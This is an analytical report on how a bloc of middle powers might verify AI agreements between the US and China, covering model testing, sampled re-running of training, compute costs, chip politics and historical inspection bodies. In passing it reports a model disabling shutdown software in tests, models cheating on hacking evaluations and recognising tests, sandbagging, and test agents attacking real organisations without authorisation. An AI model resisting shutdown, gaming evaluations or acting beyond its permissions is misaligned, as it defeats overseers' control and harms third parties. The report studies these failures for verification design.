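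A bloc could therefore start with shared methods and people who know each other. It could not simply turn the network into an inspectorate, because the United States is a member and China is not. CAISI (2026) says that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The network and the Finland–Norway call also have different members. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore belong to both, but Norway is not in the network and Finland takes part only through the European Union.

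Canada's institute has written that evaluators want to publish their methods so that others can trust the results, but hold back their most sensitive questions about weapons and hacking. Publishing those questions could help criminals and could put the test into the next model's training data. A treaty would make this problem worse, because a government whose developer had failed a test would want to see the questions before accepting the result, and its developers could then train for them. The verifier would need a large stock of unused questions, or an agreed way to show a few after each test and then discard them.

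### Who has tested Chinese models

There is no public record of an evaluator outside China testing a closed Chinese model before its release. The nearest case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, on 23 July.

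Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten tries. On the same 41 browser flaws that Japan later used, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on those 41 tasks alone. Outsiders tested a Chinese model for a few days without having its weights, but Moonshot had already released the model.

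Z.ai came closer to a pre-release review in August, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to finish its safety checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. The outside testers named in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) were all Chinese universities and security companies, including Tsinghua University and a Tencent laboratory.

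The Chinese state checks models before the public can use them, largely to see whether they avoid politically forbidden answers. Since 2023 its internet regulator has required companies to register public generative AI services. Universities and state-backed research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, and China presents it as its counterpart to UK AISI. The association has mostly represented China in discussions abroad, while its member institutes run their own evaluations. It does not seem to have published anything like the British tests of unreleased models.

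Independent Chinese testers have no better access than foreign ones. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 safety tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned of a coming shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, and in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, DeepSeek gave Fangcun no special access, so the group used the same public connection as any customer. Comparing methods with such a group would be an easy first step for Singapore's institute or Canada's, since it would not require anyone to share secrets.

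### Testing by invitation

Inspecting an unwilling party would differ from testing at a developer's invitation. A developer that invites testers gives them the right model, often in a form the public cannot get. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, the American models ran with their safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their full capabilities. Only the developer of a closed model can arrange that.

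An unwilling developer could supply last year's model, or train a new one to do badly on the subjects being tested, a practice researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Test results can mislead even an honest developer. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

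UK AISI also has no power over the companies. Its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are voluntary, and a company that disliked the results could end the arrangement. Washington can also block access, as it did for foreign users in June 2026. Nobody needs permission to test models with published weights, which makes China's released models easier for outsiders to study than America's. But a limit on development would mostly concern models that neither country had released.

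Testing carries its own risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents in one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what a criminal could do with them. It later traced part of the trouble to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, and has since tightened its security. A bloc that tested models for a treaty would need much stronger isolation from the start, because if a Chinese model broke into an American company during a test in Singapore, both governments would have reason to blame the verifier.

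### Re-running a sample of the training

Testing shows what a finished model can do, but not how much computing went into it or what else the chips did during training. A verifier could check that by re-running small pieces of the training and comparing hashes.

If a developer secretly uses part of a declared run to train a different model, it has to invent results for that part of the log to make it look as if the chips were training the declared one. If an inspector re-runs that part, the hashes will not match.

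The inspector need not repeat much. If a fraction f of the logged segments is false, and the inspector re-runs n segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of segments are false and the inspector re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The same reasoning applies to checking a sample of listed chips. To be 95% sure of catching a developer that falsified a fraction f of its log, the inspector must re-run about 3/f segments, or about 3,000 if f is 0.1%. This number does not depend on the length of the training run. The developer must hand over its hashes before it learns which segments the inspector will re-run, or it could make sure that only those segments are accurate.

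To cost this, take a run of 10^27 FLOP that the developer has logged in 300,000 equal segments. The 300 samples are then 0.1% of the run, or 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speed and 40% efficiency used earlier, a cluster of 10,000 chips delivers

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

and finishes the samples in 250,000 seconds, just under three days. The developer would have needed about 289 days for the whole run on 100,000 such chips.

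Each segment covers about 83 seconds of the developer's training, and saving the model that often takes a lot of storage. A model with a trillion weights might take 12 terabytes to save partway through training, because the software stores two running averages along with each weight. Saving all 300,000 copies would take 3.6 million terabytes. If the developer saved the model only once a day, there would be 289 segments, and catching the same falsification in 1% of the training would mean re-running more than half of them.

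One solution is for the inspector to choose which segments to keep during the training run. Every 83 seconds the developer would send a new hash, and the inspector's computer would immediately tell it whether to keep or delete that segment. The developer would store about 300 pairs of saved models, some 7,200 terabytes, which is manageable for a large data centre. This would work only for training that began after the agreement, and the connection between developer and inspector would have to stay open for months.

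### How much computing power checking takes

Europe already has public machines big enough for this. Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, Switzerland, has a little over 10,000 Nvidia chips of about the speed assumed here, and JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000. The European Commission has planned "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis by 2025, and companies have built larger sites since. The table applies the same assumptions to each and ignores differences between chip generations.

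| Cluster | AI chips | Re-running the 0.1% sample | Training the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.2 days | 3.3 years |
| A planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| xAI in Memphis, 2025 | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 145 days |

Checking a training run would take a bloc about a thousandth of the computing needed to match it. If American and Chinese companies made a total of ten runs of this size a year, sampling all ten would take 10,000 chips about a month. At the $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues assume, those chips would cost $300 million, excluding buildings and power. A dozen governments could share that cost without much trouble.

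The cost of competing also rises faster than the cost of checking. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. The computing needed for checking stays the same if the verifier aims to detect falsification of the same fraction of a run, since 300 segments of the same length take as much computing in a large run as in a small one. It rises if the two powers want to detect a fixed amount of hidden computing. In a run of 10^28 FLOP, a hidden 10^25 FLOP would be only 0.1% of the total, so the verifier would need to check about 3,000 segments, which would take 29 days on the same cluster.

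A verifier that also had to check what chips were doing between training runs would need more compute. As a rough guide, 10,000 chips running all year could repeat a thousandth of the work done by ten million equally fast chips. A bloc could supply that many chips, though one small country could not.

Testing finished models costs little by comparison. A full run through UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models at list prices, and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. The Japanese institute put the cost of running its 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 at $679, for about 74 hours of running time. These costs will probably rise, because a cheap test may understate what a determined user could do. UK AISI has found that models solve harder problems when given more computing.

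The public machines could not do the job as they stand, because research groups from many countries share them and nobody designed them to keep secrets from a government determined to steal them. A gigafactory might house a publicly funded rival to companies such as OpenAI. CFG supports a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission for a non-profit that would "push the frontiers of AI", and wants the non-profit's researchers to use the gigafactories. OpenAI would be very unlikely to send its training code to a building where that rival was training its own models. A verifier would need its own smaller, separately guarded cluster.

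### Whose chips, and whose code

Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets a total of 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips from different makers add in different orders, and training repeats such sums trillions of times, so small differences grow from one step to the next. The final hashes will then not match, even if the developer has been honest.

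Engineers have made several Nvidia chips produce identical results, but getting a Huawei chip to match an Nvidia one is harder because their designs and software differ. The verifier could accept results that are close, as long as the training segments it repeats are short enough to keep the differences small, but a cheater could then try to hide its work within the permitted margin. It would be simpler to use a cluster with both kinds of chip, so that the verifier could repeat American training on Nvidia chips and Chinese training on Huawei chips. Finland's LUMI supercomputer has neither kind, since it uses chips from the American company AMD.

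A Swiss or Singaporean cluster with Huawei chips would need Washington's permission under guidance the US Commerce Department issued in May 2025. The department warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without authorisation risked breaching American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. It made an allowance for people who obtained a chip only to analyse it, but that would not cover running thousands. Beijing, in turn, has doubts about the Nvidia chips that such a cluster would also need. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied having built. The two governments could settle both matters in the agreement itself, but they would have to do so before any checks could begin.

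Engineers from the two countries might jointly write the software for re-running. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or let one side plant a back door. They found that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Testing for chemical or biological weapons skills, by contrast, involves national-security information that a partner could leak.

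Sampling saves computing but does little to protect secrecy. To repeat even 83 seconds of training, the verifier needs the training code, the data for those 83 seconds and all the model's weights as they stood at the start. If the sample comes from the last week of the run, those weights are very nearly the finished model, and a thief could steal them while the cluster was re-running just one of the 300,000 segments.

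Developers would therefore probably insist that the re-running happen in their own buildings, in a sealed area like the one *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes. The bloc would then spend its money on engineers, guards and a few computers to install at each site, and have little use for a large cluster at home.

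## Would Washington and Beijing accept the bloc as neutral?

The engineers and guards could start work only if both governments let them in. Most of the doubt concerns China, and it rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A verifier cannot work without the consent of both the United States and China.
2. Each government will consent only if it believes that the verifier is independent of the other.
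3. The middle powers with the most skill in AI depend on Washington for chips, cloud services, intelligence or defence.
4. Beijing would therefore refuse them.

Inspectors need a government's consent to enter a data centre, so they could not count the chips in a Chinese one if Beijing refused. But the bloc could still do some monitoring from outside. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean officials can find out what their companies sell to chip factories, satellite images are for sale, and anyone can test a model with published weights. Estimates from these sources would miss a good deal, but they would not require Beijing's consent.

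A verifier may not have to look independent. OPCW inspectors monitored the United States as it destroyed its chemical weapons, which it finished doing in July 2023. They have also worked in China, where Japan is destroying chemical shells that its army abandoned in the Second World War. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, ran the IAEA from 2009 to 2019. According to a leaked 2009 US cable, he told American officials that he was firmly on their side on every key strategic decision. China stayed in the agency, and in 2015 it helped negotiate the Iran nuclear deal, which relied on IAEA inspectors.

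The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, which monitors for nuclear explosions, is a more recent case. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and both host some of the monitoring stations. Robert Floyd, an Australian, has headed the organisation since 2021. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Although Australia is a close American ally, Floyd did not back the charge, saying publicly that his network had detected nothing at that time consistent with a nuclear test explosion.

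However, none of these bodies shows outsiders what China or the United States most wants to hide. American law lets the president refuse an OPCW inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country. Beijing risks little by tolerating an Australian leading a network whose instruments in Kazakhstan would detect a large Chinese explosion whoever led it. Letting an Australian into DeepSeek would be a much greater risk, so China would care more about the inspector's nationality.

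### How closely the candidates are tied to Washington

Pax Silica is a coalition that Washington launched in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Members seem to have been included for what they can supply, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Japan and South Korea manufacture semiconductors, Australia has mineral reserves, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provide energy and money. The European Union joined in late June 2026, after France initially objected. By November, the coalition had 26 signatories.

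On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine Pax Silica partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms their cooperation in protecting sensitive technologies, including knowledge and software as well as goods, from "undue access, influence, or control". The signatories also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience. They said they would work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA (2026).

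Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Finland–Norway call eight weeks earlier. The two commitments would conflict in practice. Singapore has promised to help stop smuggling, but a Singaporean inspector checking chip identifiers in a Shanghai data centre may find chips that arrived in breach of American export rules. Beijing would want a guarantee that the inspector would not report them, which Washington would see as a promise to conceal a crime.

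The other signatories of the Finland–Norway call are almost as closely tied to the United States. Of the twenty countries that the President of the Republic of Finland lists, eleven belong to NATO. Australia is a US treaty ally, and Washington has designated Bahrain and Kenya as major non-NATO allies. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have joined Pax Silica, as has the EU, to which Ireland belongs. Only South Africa and Moldova, which is negotiating to enter the EU, have no obvious tie of this kind. Beijing need not treat every such tie as disqualifying, but if it did, it would reject almost every country in the bloc.

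Middle powers also depend on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out would leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. The paper says Washington might respond to an independent middle-power effort by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using its security relationships to discourage members. It is describing an industrial effort, but a verifier that needed 10,000 chips to re-run training samples would be open to the same pressure.

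That pressure was evident on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some hacking tasks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also shut out people defending allied countries' networks. The department withdrew the order within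 three weeks.

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a Norwegian treaty inspector reading logs at OpenAI might need a licence from the Commerce Department. Unless the agreement exempted inspectors, one party could stop the inspections with a letter. The University of Surrey recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate guarantees of access with governments, because a commercial contract did not protect them in June.

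Access has stayed uncertain since then. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI to test, although similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report covered in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute calls this "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Beijing might conclude that Britain is less of an insider than it looks, but it would gain little from a verifier that had no access to the American models.

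Countries that depend on the United States do not always do what it wants, though. After the Shenzhen summit, the Australian and Singaporean prime ministers, Anthony Albanese and Lawrence Wong, met Chinese leaders. Australia agreed to a bilateral dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Wong spoke of cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026), an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, takes this as a sign that Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration, constrains its members only loosely. As of April, the Netherlands, home to ASML, had turned down repeated American requests to sign the declaration. The United States also relies on its partners for lithography machines, optics and memory chips, so punishing them would hurt its own industry.

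### What Beijing has said

Asked on 16 November about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reports. China's foreign and commerce ministries also objected to the chip restrictions Washington announced that day, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

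China has its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi promoted at the November 2025 APEC summit as a body that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. It opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members and had 38 a month later, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The Standard gives 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without models as good as Kimi K3. Washington would find a verifier based in WAICO no easier to accept than Beijing would find a Pax Silica verifier.

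But China also attended the AI safety summit that Britain, an American ally, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it signed the declaration there. That same month it stayed out of an American-led declaration on military AI that 45 countries joined. In the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on military use sees 45 countries join*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that Beijing probably supported many of the declaration's proposals but did not want to join a US-led effort. He also thought China was unlikely to accept binding limits on its military AI. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment added that broad discussions let China learn about new ideas and look responsible. China's attendance at Bletchley Park is therefore weak evidence that it would admit British inspectors.

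Chinese officials also say that the UN should lead on global AI governance, according to The Next Web (2026). This fits China's record of accepting Japanese and Australian officials when they worked for bodies it belonged to. China would probably refuse to admit an inspectorate that American partners had designed without it, but the same people would have a better chance if they worked for an organisation China had helped to design. Beijing has apparently not commented on a middle-power verifier, so both judgements are inferences from how it has treated other bodies.

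An inspector's nationality may also matter less than the equipment the inspector uses. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that in 2026 Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they said let the United States monitor users. Chinese authorities would be just as suspicious of a Swiss inspector carrying an American laptop.

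### Washington's own objections

Washington has been more openly hostile to outside control than Beijing, although the four-step argument treats Beijing as the government that would say no. At the UN in September 2026, the United States rejected international control of AI, as Kratsios had done there a year before. After his summit with Xi the same month, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing technology with China, but if he dislikes opening up to one rival, he is unlikely to welcome twenty sets of inspectors.

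Washington might also penalise countries for belonging to a balanced body. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. According to the draft, Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The draft did not name China, but an American official confirmed that it aimed to make countries choose between the two camps. Brookings notes that the wording could also cover efforts unrelated to Beijing. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter, and the final text may differ.

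Of the countries that signed the Finland–Norway call, Kazakhstan looks, on paper, the most evenly placed between the two powers. It joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and described AI governance as a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Kazakhstan's membership in both groups caused alarm in Washington, according to Reuters.

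American hostility has limits too. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would develop an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that everyone could trust it. CAISI also remains in the international testing network. Washington objects more to a body that could tell it what to do than to one that only measures. It would be most likely to accept a verifier that had no power to set rules, reported its measurements to the two governments and left the response to them.

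### Korea, Sri Lanka and Switzerland

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons, except as replacements, and a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance. During the negotiations, the American-led UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway for the commission, and the Chinese and North Koreans nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. Each side found one of the other's choices hard to accept, so they dropped Norway, already a member of NATO, and the Soviet Union. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea, so the remaining four countries all qualified.

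The commission stationed inspection teams at five ports of entry in the north and five in the south, and kept ten mobile teams to investigate reported violations. Sweden and Switzerland supplied half of every team, and Poland and Czechoslovakia the other half, so neither pair could outvote the other. Swedish and Swiss officers complained that the north showed them only what it wanted them to see and brought in aircraft by other routes. Their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues would not confirm this. American and South Korean officials accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of spying. In June 1956 the UN Command expelled the teams from the south, and those in the north soon left. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer abide by the ban on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea.

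The commission was accepted because its membership was balanced, but that balance then stopped it from reaching findings. A verifier made up of two countries friendly to Washington and two friendly to Beijing would probably also fail to reach findings whenever they mattered.

In Sri Lanka, some ceasefire monitors had to leave because of their governments' actions. Officials from the five Nordic countries monitored the ceasefire that Norway had brokered between the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers in February 2002. In May 2006 the European Union put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations. The Tigers then demanded that the monitors from Denmark, Finland and Sweden, all EU members, leave by 1 September. About two-thirds of the mission left. The Norwegians and Icelanders continued with far fewer people until January 2008, when the Sri Lankan government abandoned the ceasefire.

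In January 2006 Norway stopped following the EU's terrorist list, except for names the UN also listed, partly to protect its work as a mediator. A country that wanted to inspect Chinese data centres could similarly stay out of American export-control schemes. Finland could do this only in part, because the EU makes many of these decisions for all its members, and Singapore would have to back out of some of what it signed in San Francisco.

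Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions. Ukraine later asked Switzerland to represent its interests in Moscow, and the Swiss agreed. In August the Russian foreign ministry refused, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral and could not act as an intermediary. Yet Switzerland went on representing Russia's interests in Georgia, as it had since those two countries broke off relations in 2008. Russia kept the arrangement that served it while rejecting the one that would have helped Ukraine, and the United States or China might treat a verifier the same way, calling it biased only when it was inconvenient.

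### Making an aligned bloc acceptable

One remedy for a deadlock like Korea's is to add members whom neither side chose. The settlement that Algeria brokered in 1981 created a tribunal to decide financial claims between the United States and Iran. Each country appoints three of the nine arbitrators, and those six choose three more from other countries. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses. The third-country arbitrators can break a tie, which makes them targets. In 1984 two Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague in The Hague. The tribunal survived, partly because a fund of Iranian money was already available to pay American claimants, and it has resolved almost all of its nearly 4,000 claims.

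An AI verifier could copy the three-part structure, but it would lose some technical expertise. WAICO members such as Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam could join the governing board immediately. None has a testing body with a record like UK AISI's, so their inspectors would need time to train, perhaps through joint exercises with the Japanese and Singaporean institutes. Until they were trained, the engineers would mostly come from countries close to Washington.

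The number of inspectors each government may reject matters more than how the verifier first chooses them. Suppose the verifier has a list of 100 qualified people, 60 from countries close to Washington, 20 from countries close to Beijing and 20 from neither camp. If each government rejects everyone from the other's camp, only 20 people remain to inspect two of the world's largest computing industries. If each can reject only ten, at least 80 remain. Both governments should also approve the list before anyone needs to travel.

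Mixed teams would avoid some rejections, because a Chinese-approved and an American-approved inspector would watch each other as well as the site, and both would sign every reading. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let Russia and Western countries photograph each other's territory from the air, with officials from the inspected country on board and the pictures available to every member. But mixed teams are slower, since two people with different instructions must agree on what they saw. The large site in the earlier example reached its cap in about 29 days, so a team that took three weeks to agree on a surprise visit would arrive near the end of the run.

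Published methods take less time, at least for counting chips. To choose which chips to check, each government picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the verifier adds them to determine which entries on the list the inspectors will check. Neither government can steer the choice by changing its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match. This holds even if the inspector comes from a NATO country. Evaluators could not be as open about their test questions.

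The nuclear-test organisation in Vienna sends its data to all members, and its treaty leaves each government to judge whether a detected event was a nuclear explosion. If an AI verifier did the same with chip counts, Beijing would have to trust that the count was honest, but not a Canadian's conclusion about what it meant. Washington and Beijing would then argue over the conclusion themselves, which an outside verifier is partly meant to prevent.

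MacCarthy proposes a still lighter arrangement, in which a neutral technical body would write standards for the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models against them. The United States could enforce the standards on foreign open-weight models by requiring platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host only certified ones. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. This arrangement needs much less neutrality because each government would enforce the rules on its own territory. It also covers less, since a developer could keep a dangerous model to itself without seeking a certificate.

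The last remedy is to choose a director from a less aligned country. The IAEA's first director was a former American congressman, Sterling Cole. In 1961 the Soviet Union also opposed his successor, the Swedish scientist Sigvard Eklund, although Sweden belonged to no alliance. Eklund stayed for twenty years, which suggests that a director can win acceptance in office even though no nationality guarantees it beforehand. That takes years, however, and a first AI agreement may not have them. A Brazilian or South African director of a largely European and Asian staff would be a reasonable start. The director would need the power to hire and dismiss inspectors, or the countries that paid their salaries would still be in charge.

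These remedies could make a bloc acceptable for counting chips and jointly testing released models. They help much less with inspections inside laboratories, where a leak could give the other side a permanent advantage.

### A coalition that deters both powers

Some writers propose that middle powers stop trying to look neutral. Under the plan mentioned earlier for a coalition to prevent superintelligence, a binding treaty would require members to restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed verification system, members would jointly escalate from stronger export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

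The plan has an advantage over a neutral inspectorate because it can start without the consent of Washington or Beijing. It rests on the fear that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead that nobody can close. If that happened, a good reputation in both capitals would be worth little to a middle power that had stayed out of the contest, because it would have to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty.

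The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. On rough current figures, the twenty countries behind the Finland–Norway call have about 15% of output and 6% of population. With the rest of the European Union, they would easily pass the output threshold but still have less than 10% of the population. In practice the coalition would need India, which signed the San Francisco Declaration, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

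Members would then have to withstand retaliation from both sides. Most of their advanced AI runs on American chips, and China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals tallied by the International Energy Agency, with an average share of about 70%, according to The Standard. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their own positions in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

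One body could hardly both inspect the two powers and deter them. Neither Washington nor Beijing would declare its chips to a group whose members reserved a right to attack data centres. The members' own interests would also distort their findings. If a report against the United States obliged Germany to embargo one of its largest customers, German officials would have a strong reason to prefer an inconclusive report. A country with little American trade could accuse the United States freely.

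UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how ties to national governments can undermine an inspection body's neutrality. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for banned weapons with experts on loan from governments. In December 1998, hours after its chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. The UN replaced it with a commission that employed its own inspectors, but Iraq admitted them only in November 2002, under threat of invasion.

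One body could apply pressure while another verifies, and the coalition plan does leave verification to a separate framework. Pressure from one group can even help another group's inspectors. In 2015, American, European and UN sanctions gave Iran a reason to accept closer IAEA inspection. But the countries applying that pressure had economies many times the size of Iran's, while middle powers would be pressuring the world's two largest economies. Any country that joined in would find it hard to send inspectors to either of them afterwards.
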